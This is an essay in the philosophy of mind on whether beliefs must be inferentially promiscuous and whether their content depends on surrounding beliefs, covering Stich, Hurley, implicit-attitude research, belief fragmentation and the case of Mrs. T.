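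She prefers to distinguish the states of a whole person from the states of the person's subsystems. Ani sees the dots and forms beliefs about them, but only a part of her measures disparity. People explain Ani's actions by citing her reasons, while psychologists explain how her visual system performs a task by breaking it into smaller operations. This distinction correctly classes the experience of green as a state of the whole person. But it does not settle what makes a state Ani's own. One obvious answer is that she can use it in her reasoning generally, which makes integration the test again. The objection also does not affect the narrower claim that a state must draw on the thinker's concepts to be a belief, since on most views seeing a shade of green is not a belief.

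### Animals that reason in some contexts only

Some animals seem to act for reasons without being able to use the same information in every context. Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, describes them as having islands of practical rationality. Suppose a monkey has seen that A dominates B and that B dominates C. It has never seen A and C together, but it works out that A dominates C and takes this into account in pursuing various goals. The same monkey might be unable to work out which of two trees has more fruit by comparing each with a third. Hurley offered this example as a possibility. Evolution might have provided the ability to reason about rank, where it was most valuable, without the concepts needed to apply the same pattern to fruit.

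Experiments on rats come closer to showing information that reaches one kind of behaviour and not another. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar and to approach the place where it arrived. Experimenters then made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with nausea. The rats immediately approached the place less, but they kept pressing the lever as much as before until they encountered the sugar again. In some sense they already knew that the sugar was bad, but at first this knowledge affected only their approach.

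Hurley's main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee trained by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, that dish went to another chimpanzee and Sheba got the remaining one. She pointed to the dish with more sweets far more often than chance would predict, and so kept getting fewer. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller numeral, and so received the larger number of sweets. When Boysen brought back the real sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the dish with more.

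One explanation is that Sheba could reason about the rule only when symbols stood in for the food. Another is that her knowledge of the rule was available all along, but an impulse to point at the bigger pile overrode it. Boysen later tested five chimpanzees with some mixed pairs, with sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. If impulse were the problem, the sweets should have been especially hard to resist when the alternative was a numeral. Yet three of the five did as well on these pairs as on pairs of numerals. Hurley takes this to favour the first explanation, but she admits that it is not conclusive and that the animals may differ.

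Hurley holds that an animal acts for a reason only if it can combine the same goal with different means and the same means with different goals, and can make mistakes. She calls this flexible combination "holism", but it differs from holism about the content of beliefs and doesn't require promiscuity. Her argument concerns reasons for action, though, and she grants for the sake of argument that reasons for belief require concepts. Her argument therefore counts against Stich's claim only if an animal that acts for a reason must also believe something. Someone who accepts that must say either that the monkey has beliefs about rank that are not promiscuous, or that it acts on states that resemble beliefs but have a narrower use.

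There may be no deep fact about which description is right. Hurley considers the objection that concepts come in degrees, so that the monkey has rudimentary ones, and replies that this would only restate her position. One can treat belief likewise and say that the monkey believes, to a limited degree, that A dominates C. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it gives up the idea that promiscuity settles whether a state is a belief. Sterelny replies to Hurley's original paper in *Charting control-space*. He agrees with her that animals are not all either full agents or creatures of habit, but he doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for describing the animals in between. On his view, a biologist might describe exactly what information guides which of the monkey's actions without needing to decide what it believes.

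### Do people's spoken judgements meet the standard?

Jack Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that the beliefs people express in words have gaps too. Many people cannot think of an answer when asked whether any four-letter English word ends in E-N-Y, though they can spell "deny" when asked. They can also spell "many", "tiny", "pony" and "puny", but they do not put these facts together and conclude that every vowel can come before N-Y in a four-letter word. Marley-Payne also imagines Maya, who finds her way around Brussels using a mental picture of its streets. She cannot put much of the picture into words, and when a course teaches her what percentage of the city is green space, she cannot use the figure to improve the picture.

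Marley-Payne concludes that a belief need not be integrated with all of a person's other beliefs. The spelling example does not quite establish this if the standard concerns possible inferences. Someone stuck on E-N-Y would answer at once if another person mentioned "deny", so the difficulty is in finding the premise rather than combining it with anything. Marley-Payne anticipates a similar reply, that only barriers in the basic design of the mind should count. He answers that the mind may turn out to consist of many separate modules, so that no state would meet the requirement, and that a requirement about the mind's hidden design loses the intuitive appeal of the original claim. The objection to the spelling example is also weaker against Maya's case, because reminding her of what she knows would not turn the picture into words.

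If a state only has to be integrated with enough others to count as a belief, many states that people cannot report will qualify. Marley-Payne describes Ben, who hears that the bridge on his way to work is closed and tells everyone that he will take another road. The next morning he sets off for the bridge anyway. He brings his dry cleaning because the old route goes past the cleaner's, and if he wanted a bagel, he would change the route to pass a deli. The state guiding Ben evidently combines with his other knowledge and his desires. It is much less isolated than a stored rule of grammar, although it conflicts with what he sincerely says.

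In a commentary on the paper, Keith Frankish accepts that both conflicting states in such cases are beliefs. He suggests that they belong to two fairly separate systems, one for conscious reflection and one for everything else, and that a belief needs to be integrated only with others in its own system. Marley-Payne replies that people's beliefs divide into more than two groups, and proposes that a person believes something relative to a task. Ben would then believe, for the purpose of conversation, that the bridge is closed and, for the purpose of driving, that it is open. Both proposals keep integration as a mark of belief, but only within limits, and neither supports Stich's picture of a single network.

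### Suppositions

A state can also combine freely with conditionals without being a belief. Sanjay does not believe that whales are fish, but he supposes it for the sake of argument. He believes that if whales are fish they have gills, so he concludes, within the supposition, that whales have gills. He could do the same with any other conditional that begins "if whales are fish".

Stich could reply that the claim was about inferences that produce beliefs, and that the supposition does not lead Sanjay to believe that whales have gills. But suppositions do produce beliefs in other ways. Sanjay may recall that whales have lungs and no gills, and conclude that the supposition was false. The reply also assumes that we know which of Sanjay's states are beliefs. This is reasonable when the question is whether one more state belongs with them, which is how Stich used the test. The test is less helpful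 with a creature that may have no beliefs at all, since the parts of an elaborate pretence could be connected to one another in much the same way as beliefs are.

An account of belief must therefore add something to promiscuity, and one candidate is a role in guiding action. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, gives the example of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge and infers that there is no need to buy more. A person who merely supposes this can reach the same conclusion within the supposition, but will probably still stop at the shop. Action is an imperfect guide to belief, though, because people also act on assumptions they do not believe. For example, someone trained to handle every gun as if it were loaded may be sure that a particular gun is not.

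Helton argues that any belief must be capable of rational revision in response to strong enough evidence against it. She reasons that rationality requires people to revise their beliefs when they have such evidence, and that it cannot require what their psychology makes impossible. Someone may have this capacity even when strong emotion or inattention keeps them from giving up a belief, just as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile. Helton does not claim that the capacity is enough to make a state a belief. Some assumptions have it too, since a builder who assumes that a beam is sound may drop the assumption when a crack appears. The requirement to revise distinguishes beliefs from assumptions better than the capacity does. If Sanjay believed that whales are fish, he would have to reconsider given the evidence about their lungs, but he can go on supposing it for as long as the argument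 is useful.

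## Do people's beliefs in fact feed inference this widely?

Stich's claim is about the inferences a person can draw, but an experiment can record only those that people do draw. The claim is supported if people easily draw an inference they were not attempting. The evidence comes from people who were not trying to reason, from attitudes that people deny having, and from beliefs that people use in one setting and ignore in another.

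### Inferences people draw without trying

If almost any belief can combine with a suitable conditional, the mind needs some general process for combining them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think this process works automatically, and one experiment they cite used a premise that people did not notice. In *Deduction without awareness* (2012), Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues showed students sentences about an imaginary blackboard, such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A digit then flashed for a twentieth of a second between two strings of random characters. Another digit followed, and the students judged whether it was odd or even. If the flashed digit was 3, a student who combined it with the sentence would already have inferred 8, and should judge 8 faster.

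The experimenters dropped 13 of the 54 students for remembering the sentences poorly. The other 41 took about 600 milliseconds to judge a digit that could be inferred by modus ponens from the sentence and the hidden digit, roughly 21 milliseconds less than when the hidden digit was unrelated to the sentence. None of them reported noticing a hidden digit. An association between 3 and 8 should also have made them faster when the hidden digit was 8 and the final digit was 3, but in those trials they were only about 10 milliseconds faster, which could easily have been chance. They were no faster when the sentence was "There is a 3 or there is an 8".

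The effect was also narrow. The students showed no sign of inferring B from "A or B" and "not A", though people usually make this inference correctly when they reason deliberately. In a later experiment, sentences such as "all a with b" did not produce the effect either.

It is less certain that the students were unaware of the digit. In a second experiment, Reverberi and colleagues told students to look for a hidden character and say whether it was a number or a letter. The 13 students in the main analysis were right 56% of the time, slightly better than guessing. In a third experiment, the effect remained among students who could not detect anything about the hidden digit. But Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns against selecting unaware participants by their test scores like this. The scores depend partly on luck, so a group chosen for scoring at chance will include some people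 who can see a little but were unlucky. Tal and Mudrik (2024) ran two large experiments on a related 2012 finding, that people can follow invisible instructions to add numbers, and did not replicate it.

Even if the modus ponens result is sound, it creates a difficulty for Stich. The students apparently combined new information with an arbitrary conditional they had read only seconds before, which is what promiscuity requires of a belief. But they could not report the new information. Either people have some beliefs that they cannot report even when nothing is repressing them, or a state that is not a belief can serve as a premise alongside a conditional.

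Other experiments show people the premises and tell them to ignore the logic. For example, someone reads that all birds fly and that penguins are birds, then has to say only whether "penguins fly" is believable. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that people are slower to reject the conclusion when it follows from the premises. People remain sensitive to logical form while holding other material in memory, and even when told to respond at random. This is good evidence that people process the form of an argument automatically. It tells us less about the beliefs they already have, because the experimenter has already selected the premises and presented them together.

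Infants may use the same pattern of inference across different subjects, unlike Hurley's imagined monkey, which could reason about rank but not about fruit. In one experiment, twelve-month-olds saw a snake and a ball disappear behind a screen, then saw one of them go into a cup but could not see which. When the snake reappeared from behind the screen, they expected the ball to be in the cup. In another experiment, infants of the same age used a similar process of elimination to work out where someone would reach for a preferred toy. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take these results as evidence of logical inference before language, though they acknowledge that Susan Carey, a leading psychologist in the area, is sceptical of this reading. An infant might picture the possibilities one at a time without representing "or" and "not".

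### Do implicit attitudes enter into inferences?

Implicit attitudes are a harder test, because people often sincerely deny the corresponding belief. Psychologists usually measure them with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names or pictures and pleasant or unpleasant words as fast as they can. Many people pair white-sounding names with pleasant words faster than they pair black-sounding names with pleasant words. Most psychologists have explained such results by associations, which link ideas or feelings without representing how they are related. Because an association can't be true or false, it can't serve as a premise in an inference.

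In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs. His argument depends on how associations change. Someone who associates salt with pepper will gradually stop if one keeps appearing without the other. Repeated exposure to the opposite feeling may also change an association that involves a good or bad feeling. But a good argument against thinking of pepper won't stop salt from bringing it to mind. So if reasons or evidence can directly change an implicit attitude, it is not just an association.

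One of his main examples is a 2005 experiment by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues. They showed participants a photograph of a stranger with statements about that person that were either all favourable or all unfavourable. They then introduced a second stranger and told participants whether the first liked or disliked the second. When the first stranger had been described unfavourably and disliked the second, participants' implicit attitudes toward the second were positive, as if they had reasoned that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. If feelings simply added up, those attitudes should have been especially negative, since both pieces of information were negative.

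Mandelbaum also relies on experiments by Aiden Gregg and colleagues with two invented tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. One group of participants saw 240 pairings of the tribes with words such as "barbaric" and "benevolent". Another group was asked only to suppose that one tribe was savage and the other peaceful. Both groups showed the same degree of bias on the Implicit Association Test. In a further experiment, the participants who had done the supposing learned that a third tribe, the Jebbians, was equivalent to the Niffites. They then had the same implicit attitude toward the Jebbians as toward the Niffites, without seeing any pairings. Mandelbaum concludes that the attitudes are inferentially promiscuous.

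The transfer from one tribe to another looks like an inference, but a short one within a single subject. Stich's claim would require an attitude toward the Niffites to contribute to conclusions about the weather or train times as well. It is also odd that just supposing a tribe is savage would make someone believe it. Sanjay can suppose that whales are fish without coming to dislike whale-watching trips or look for gills. When Gregg's team asked participants to suppose that the tribes' characters were swapped, the bias weakened but did not reverse. Mandelbaum replies that people also hold on to ordinary beliefs against good evidence. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the first supposition had so much more effect than the second.

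Levy (2014), in *Neither Fish nor Fowl*, accepts that implicit attitudes are more than associations, but argues that they respond to other mental states too patchily to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post for the philosophy blog Brains, he gives examples of both the responsiveness and its limits. People will pay more for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but washing the clothes lowers what they will pay. They don't dislike washed clothes in general, so the drop seems to result from some kind of inference, perhaps that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind. But people are also uneasy about a container labelled "not poison", as though the "not" were missing. Levy allows that ordinary beliefs also fall short of full promiscuity, but he thinks implicit attitudes fall so much further short that they belong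 to another kind.

Levy also questions whether the inferences in Mandelbaum's evidence involve implicit attitudes. Stammers (2017), in *A patchier picture still*, reports Levy's point that Gawronski's participants saw all the information consciously. They could have reasoned explicitly about the strangers and then acquired an implicit attitude that matched their conclusion. Stammers replies that the experimenters used an implicit measure. But the measure shows only what kind of attitude the participants ended up with, not what kind of state was involved in their reasoning.

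### Negation and conditionals

Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, proposes a less demanding test than promiscuity. A belief must at least be sensitive to logical form, so that it responds differently to "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason", and similarly to two sentences that say the same thing in a different order. A state that cannot do this cannot take part properly in inference, whether widely or only in some areas. Madva thinks implicit attitudes fail this test completely, and respond only to which things people see, hear or think of together, and in what order.

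In 2008, Gawronski and colleagues found that rejecting stereotypical pairings of faces and words increased participants' bias, while affirming pairings that went against the stereotype reduced it. Participants seemed to register the pairing but not its rejection. A study from 2000 had seemed to show that rejecting stereotypes reduces bias, but its participants had done both tasks, pressing "NO" at stereotypical pairings and "YES" at pairings that went against the stereotype. As Madva acknowledges, the 2008 study did not compare affirming and rejecting the same pairings, which would have been the direct test.

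Another experiment avoids the complications of existing prejudice. Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan introduced participants to four kinds of alien. One appeared just before a horrible scream began and another just before it stopped, while the other two did the same with a relaxing melody. Participants said they preferred the alien that stopped the scream to the one that started it, so they clearly understood the difference. But in their implicit attitudes, they favoured both aliens that appeared with the melody over both that appeared with the scream, regardless of whether an alien started or stopped the sound.

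Madva's evidence about conditionals is weaker. In a simulation where participants had to "shoot" only people holding guns, those who rehearsed the sentence "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot" made fewer mistakes than people with no plan. Those who rehearsed "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun", which means much the same thing, did no better than people with no plan. Perhaps the order of the words matters more than their logical form. But the second sentence may just be harder to think through under time pressure, and Madva suggests testing "I will shoot, if I see a person with a gun" instead.

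Later experiments tested conditionals more directly. According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) gave participants pairs of conditionals about an invented person called Ibbonif. For example, a green circle would mean that Ibbonif was trustworthy, and a purple pentagon would mean that Ibbonif was malicious. The name appeared with one good word and one bad word, so associations should have cancelled out, but participants' implicit attitudes depended on which shape they then saw. When participants saw a single conditional and no shape, they formed no implicit attitude, although the name had appeared beside "malicious". In another version, no conclusion about Ibbonif followed logically from what participants saw. Those who had accepted the same kind of fallacy on a separate question changed their implicit attitudes as if the conclusion did follow, while those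 who had rejected the fallacy did not.

These results are hard to reconcile with Madva's strongest claim, that logical form makes no difference to implicit attitudes. But Madva had already described how logical form could affect them indirectly. If a friend persuades someone to stand up and their blood pressure drops, nobody concludes that blood pressure responds to arguments. Similarly, a person might consciously conclude that Ibbonif is malicious, feel some dislike as a result, and thereby acquire an implicit attitude. This explanation fits the fallacy experiment well, because people's implicit attitudes followed whatever their explicit reasoning allowed. If this explanation is right, the conscious belief is inferentially promiscuous and the implicit attitude is only one of its effects.

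An older experiment on arguments for hiring more black professors gives some support for an indirect route. Strong arguments reduced implicit bias more than weak ones did, which Mandelbaum took as evidence of belief. But the researchers attributed the effect to the number of favourable thoughts that the strong arguments prompted. Madva complains that experimenters rarely check whether such effects last even a day. Byrd (2019) argues in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments* that if interventions that do not work by association succeed, they count against both the associative view and its recent rival.

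### Are ordinary beliefs any less patchy?

Stammers accepts much of Levy's description of implicit attitudes but denies that it separates them from beliefs. For Levy's distinction to hold, every belief would have to respond to other mental states more widely than every implicit attitude, with a noticeable gap between the two groups. Stammers argues that they overlap. Some implicit attitudes influence many judgements. For example, a manager's implicit bias in favour of men can affect whom they hire, promote and praise. And some ordinary beliefs, which people hold consciously and defend when challenged, respond to very little.

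Several of Stammers's examples come from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. People may prefer a ticket in one lottery to a ticket in another, yet put a higher price on the second, and some do not change their minds when experimenters point out the conflict. Stammers also discusses Solomon, an imaginary student who grew up believing that women cannot think abstractly. After a year at college among women who think abstractly, he still believes it.

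These cases show that beliefs can resist evidence and conflict with one another. They are weaker evidence about promiscuity, because a belief that nothing can dislodge may still be a premise for many conclusions. Solomon's prejudice supports many inferences, including that a woman in his logic class will fail, that the college should not have admitted her, and that he will win a bet on her marks. Levy makes promiscuity and responsiveness to evidence easy to confuse by calling them "two sides of the same coin", but Stich needs only promiscuity.

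Stammers is probably right that the states psychologists study show no clean break in how widely they can feed inference. But typical cases can still differ greatly even if the states lie on a continuum with some overlap. Solomon can combine his prejudice with any conditional someone offers him. Nobody has yet shown that an implicit attitude can be combined this way unless the person first becomes aware of it or forms a matching conscious belief.

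### Separate stores of belief

Conflicting beliefs suggest another possibility, that each belief is promiscuous only among the beliefs stored with it. The philosopher David Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis could go on believing them because he rarely had all three in mind at once.

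In *Seeing and Believing* (2008), Andy Egan developed this idea into a model of the mind in which different bodies of belief guide different behaviour in different situations. He argued that such fragmentation could be useful even to a mind with unlimited processing power. If perception produces some beliefs automatically, without checking them, a mind with a single body of beliefs would immediately adjust all its other beliefs to fit any mistaken ones. Fragmentation can keep such a mistake from spreading to everything else.

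In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose a more detailed model of storage, in which the mind has many stores, or fragments, and normally uses and updates one at a time. They contrast this with a "web" in which all of a person's beliefs sit in one store, guide action together and adjust to stay consistent whenever one changes. On their model, the mind removes contradictions within a fragment but does not automatically remove those between fragments. It may also keep several copies of the same belief in different places, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to give up. They suggest that this is why people find it easier to give up almost any other belief than the belief that they are good or clever.

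Bendaña and Mandelbaum's model predicts that a change of surroundings can affect what people remember and do, even when the change is irrelevant to the task. They find evidence for this in conditioning. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then hears the bell in another room many times without food until it stops salivating. Back in the first room, it salivates at the bell again. The same thing happens in people, in some studies after as many as 160 trials of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the unlearning changed only the copy in use at the time. They give the same explanation for why implicit biases tend to return soon after experimenters reduce them.

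Redundant copies would also help with a problem for the view that implicit attitudes are beliefs. As *Biased by our imaginings* reports, the philosopher Jules Holroyd has pointed out that someone's implicit and explicit attitudes may have the same content. A sexist who says that women are weak may also hold that attitude implicitly. If these are two beliefs, content alone does not determine how many beliefs a person has. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can say that the sexist has one belief stored twice, and that an argument may change one copy without changing the other.

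However, the conditioning evidence supports fragmented belief only indirectly. A dog's response to a bell may depend on an association rather than a belief, a question Bendaña and Mandelbaum deliberately leave open. Memory also generally depends on cues, so the first room might just remind the dog of what it learned there, which would explain the result without separate stores.

In *Against Fragmentation* (2014), the philosopher Aaron Norby objected that talk of fragments explains nothing psychological. For example, if we put Lewis's beliefs in different fragments only because he did not use them together, the fragments cannot explain why he did not. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are vulnerable to this objection because they define stores partly by patterns of access. They see no important difference between having two stores but being able to use only one at a time and having one store but being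 able to search only half of it. They also admit that they have no idea how to tell poor organization from a poor search.

Defenders of the fragmentation model can answer that it does more than redescribe Lewis's mistake, since it predicts that irrelevant changes of context will matter and that contradictions will survive more easily between fragments than within them. The second prediction has content only if researchers can identify a fragment before looking for contradictions. They could do so by showing that the same group of beliefs becomes available or unavailable together across many tasks. A separate cue for each belief would not produce stable groups.

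Whichever explanation is right, this kind of fragmentation does not refute Stich's claim. Lewis could consider his three beliefs together and see that they conflict, so nothing in the beliefs prevented him from reasoning with all of them. The same is true of people who can spell "deny" but cannot think of a word ending in E-N-Y. A stored rule of grammar is different, because no reminder would let a speaker use it as a premise.

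Fragmentation does count against the stronger view that everything a person believes is available at once for every question. Fodor's interconnected web comes close to this view, but Stich needed only the possibility of combining any two beliefs. A fragment would threaten that only if its contents could never be combined with those of another, however much the person was reminded or helped. Maya's mental picture of Brussels, most of which she cannot put into words, may be isolated in this way, though Lewis's beliefs about the railway are not.

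### Beliefs confined to certain settings

Some beliefs seem to affect only one part of a person's life, even when the person is well aware of them. Stammers borrows from Bortolotti the case of Nishad, who wears a charm because he believes it brings him luck. Nishad also believes that physical objects have no special power to bring luck. He does not conclude that similar objects are lucky too, or begin to doubt the laws of physics. Surveys have found such superstitions among students, athletes, police officers and medical staff.

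In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argued that many religious beliefs are similarly confined and are a separate attitude, which he called religious credence. Factual beliefs, such as the belief that a shop closes at six, guide what a person does in every setting and give way to evidence. Religious credences guide people mainly in religious settings, such as worship, and are much less open to evidence. If he is right, religious credences, like Sanjay's supposition that whales are fish, are not counterexamples to promiscuity. Levy replied in 2017 that ordinary factual beliefs also vary with context, so this variation does not show that religious beliefs are a different attitude.

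Another possible explanation is that their content confines these beliefs. Someone who believes that ancestors listen at the family tomb has little use for that belief while mending a roof, just as someone who believes that Saturn has rings has little use for that belief at the supermarket. If so, the belief could combine with any other, but few of the person's other beliefs connect it with everyday matters. A conditional belief, such as that the ancestors would be angry if the roof were tin, would supply the connection. If the believer accepts this and then chooses thatch, the belief about ancestors was already able to combine with others as ordinary beliefs do.

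To separate the two explanations, researchers would need beliefs whose content plainly bears on an everyday decision. Political beliefs may offer better examples than religious ones. Suppose a man insists that the government is about to seize everyone's savings, but leaves his own in the bank. The claim is clearly relevant to where he keeps his money, so irrelevance can't explain why he does nothing. He may not mean what he says, or his attitude may be like Van Leeuwen's credence, serving to express loyalty rather than to guide how he manages money. He may also believe that the government will seize savings wherever people keep them. A further belief could explain religious cases too, since someone who prays for a cure and also sees a doctor may believe that God works through doctors.

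The man's handling of his money therefore doesn't settle the matter. It would help to ask him what follows for someone with savings in that bank. If he readily says that the person should withdraw them, he can use the belief as a premise, and what remains to be explained is why he doesn't act on the conclusion. If he can't see that anything follows, even when the further beliefs are pointed out to him, then his attitude isn't connected to his other beliefs in the way Stich thought typical of belief.

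## Does what a person believes depend on what else the person believes?

Inferential promiscuity may help to show that a state is a belief, but it cannot show which belief it is. Ani's belief that salmon are fish and her belief that her brother is generous can each contribute to almost any conclusion, yet they are different beliefs. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich considered what distinguishes one belief from another. He argued that, as people ordinarily think of belief, what someone believes depends partly on what else that person believes.

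He used people's judgements about particular cases as evidence. He admitted that these judgements are fallible and that rewording a question can change them. But he wanted to describe the everyday concept of belief accurately before asking whether a science of the mind should use it, and he suspected that it should not.

### The narrow causal account

Stich was arguing against what he called the narrow causal account. On this account, two people have the same belief if the same stimuli and mental states would cause their belief states, and those belief states would cause the same further mental states and behaviour. The account is narrow because it leaves out the person's history and surroundings. Stich discussed a version on which beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, and to make this vivid he imagined the sentences written on a tiny screen in the head.

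The pattern includes the effects a belief would have as well as those it has had. Stich believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates was a man, and he once inferred from these that Socrates was mortal. Otto also believes that all men are mortal, but he has never drawn this conclusion, because he has never heard of Socrates or perhaps thinks Socrates was a dachshund. On the narrow causal account, he and Stich still have the same belief about men, because Otto would draw the conclusion too if he came to believe that Socrates was a man.

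Promiscuity and the narrow causal account both concern the inferences a belief could take part in, but the account also claims that these potential inferences, together with links to stimuli and behaviour, determine which belief a state is. On this account, a person can therefore gain or lose any number of other beliefs without changing this one, provided that it would still interact with them in the same way.

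### Mrs. T

Stich's main counterexample, in the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, is the case of Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still liked to recount it and explain its effect on the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she could not remember what the president did or who George Washington was.

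A few weeks before Mrs. T died, Stich asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she said that he was assassinated. But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies. She no longer remembered what dying was, and could not say whether she had died herself. When Stich asked again about McKinley, she repeated that he was assassinated.

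Stich simplified the medical facts by supposing that the illness had erased most of the sentences on Mrs. T's screen but left her ability to reason intact. He reports that nearly everyone he asked said clearly that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. On the narrow causal account, however, she still believed it, because the sentence was still on the screen and would have interacted with the lost sentences just as it used to if someone had restored them.

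Stich also imagined telling Mrs. T that if McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio. She replies that in that case he is buried in Ohio. She could presumably do the same with any other conditional that began the same way, as long as she could understand it. Unlike a stored rule of grammar, her state is one she can report and use as a premise for almost any conclusion, so it passes both tests that Stich proposed in 1978. Yet by common judgement she has lost the belief that McKinley was assassinated. If that judgement is right, a state can keep its potential promiscuity after it stops being the belief it once was.

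### Paul, the child and the Hindenburg

Mrs. T's illness might affect people's judgement of her case, so Stich's next example involves no illness. He imagined future scientists who express part of a rich new theory by saying "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." By some freak event, the sentence they store in their heads also appears in the head of Paul, who is alive today and knows nothing else of the theory. Paul sometimes says the words. If he had the rest of the theory, his sentence would interact with it as theirs does, so on the narrow causal account he shares their belief. Stich thought most people would deny this and would hardly call Paul's state a belief at all.

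A more familiar case is that of Stich's son, who said at the age of eight that E = mc². Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was very different from the one he would express with the same equation after another decade or two of interest in science. The state itself might be able to have much the same effects at both ages, but the boy would have gained many other beliefs about physics.

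Sometimes people cannot decide whether two beliefs are the same. The future scientists presumably agree that the airship Hindenburg exploded because of the hydrogen in it, but much of what they believe about hydrogen is new. Stich found that most people who had not studied the philosophical theories felt that the scientists both do and do not share this belief with people today. There was likewise no moment in Mrs. T's decline when her belief stopped being the belief that McKinley was assassinated. If Paul acquired the new theory one sentence at a time, there would be no moment when he began to share the scientists' belief.

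Potential inferences also seemed to matter to Stich. He imagined nine men, Dave 1 to Dave 9, whose reasoning suddenly breaks down while the sentences on their screens stay the same. Dave 1 loses only the ability to link two conditionals together. Each man after him has one more defect, and Dave 8 can no longer use modus ponens. He still says that if it's raining he should take his umbrella, and he believes that it is raining, but he does not conclude that he should take it. Stich was strongly inclined to deny that Dave 8 believes the conditional. Apparently a person can lose a belief either by losing the surrounding beliefs, as Mrs. T did while she could still combine the beliefs she had, or by keeping them but losing the ability to combine them, as Dave 8 did.

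Other large differences seem not to matter. Helen Keller could neither see nor hear, so she could never have come to believe that there was a cat in the next room by seeing or hearing it. Yet if someone she trusted had told her that the cat was there, most people would say that she came to believe the same thing as anyone else who was told.

### Belief ascription as comparison

In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich explained these judgements by what people do when they ascribe a belief. Suppose Sanjay says that Ani believes that whales are fish. On Stich's account, Sanjay says "whales are fish" as if he meant it, and claims that Ani is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead Sanjay to say it sincerely. Sanjay does not have to be in that state himself, but he uses his own mind as the standard of comparison.

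Stich once hoped to define when two beliefs have identical content. He gave up because the cases of Mrs. T, Paul and the Daves all vary by degree, and he replaced identity with similarity. Two belief states can be similar in their causal pattern, which is all the narrow causal account considers. They can also be similar in the beliefs that surround them, which Stich called ideological similarity, or in reference, meaning that the words the two people would use refer to the same things. He did not claim that this list was complete.

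Which similarity counts depends on the conversation. People discussing climate will say that the Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba, and people discussing political systems will say the opposite. Stich thought that belief ascription worked the same way. Suppose two quiz-show producers want a question that little Alice cannot answer. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows it is mc². Nobody would find the objection odd, but if Alice needed to use the equation to solve a problem, people would be inclined to deny that she believes that E equals mc².

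Which surrounding beliefs matter when comparing what two people believe can depend on the conversation. Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois, and they agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas of abstract art. Stich held that their beliefs count as similar in a conversation about the bourgeoisie, and as different in one where the nature of abstract art is important.

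Mrs. T's case can also be told in a way that suggests the opposite verdict. Stich imagined that, late in her illness, she sees someone she cares for apparently suffering electric shocks. She is told that she can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he was not, and she rushes to the red button. Stich found it almost impossible not to say that she does this because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. He explained that the story draws attention to the role her state can play in inference, which is normal, and away from how few related beliefs she has left.

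One might object that similarity comes in degrees and belief does not. Stich replied that everyday concepts often come in degrees even when their grammar doesn't show it. We don't call one thing "coucher" than another, but we can line up pieces of furniture so that each is less like a couch than the one before.

A more serious difficulty is that almost any pattern of answers could be attributed to context, because Stich gave no rule for working out how much weight each kind of similarity has in a given conversation. He left the details to whoever might build a computer model of the process. Researchers could still test the theory's implication that, if the context stays the same, people should become less willing to ascribe the belief as the surrounding beliefs disappear.

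### How many other beliefs matter?

Mrs. T has forgotten what assassination is, so perhaps she lacks the concept. Molecularists hold that having the concept requires only a few beliefs, such as that assassinated people are dead, so losing those few would be enough to explain why she lacks it.

Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, points out that all the beliefs that matter in Stich's examples are closely related to the one in question. Mrs. T forgets about death, assassination and presidents. Suppose she had instead forgotten every recipe and capital city she knew, but remembered that McKinley was shot and died. Few people would doubt that she still believed he was assassinated. Mrs. T's case supports the view that a belief depends on some others, but gives no reason to think that it depends on all or even most of them.

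Stich cautiously wrote that the content people ascribe depends, "more or less holistically", on the whole network of related beliefs, and "related" may exclude the recipes. But he could ask the molecularist exactly which beliefs the concept of assassination requires, and the gradual course of Mrs. T's illness suggests that there is no exact list. Still, the lack of an exact list does not make every belief relevant, just as baldness depends only on a man's hair even though nobody can say how many hairs he must lose to be bald.

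### Belief, understanding and description

Perhaps people notice that Mrs. T no longer understands what she is saying and mistake this for a lack of belief. A defender of the narrow causal account could say that she still has the belief but can no longer explain it or do much with it. The story of the two buttons supports this defence, since people seem willing to say in that case that she does believe it.

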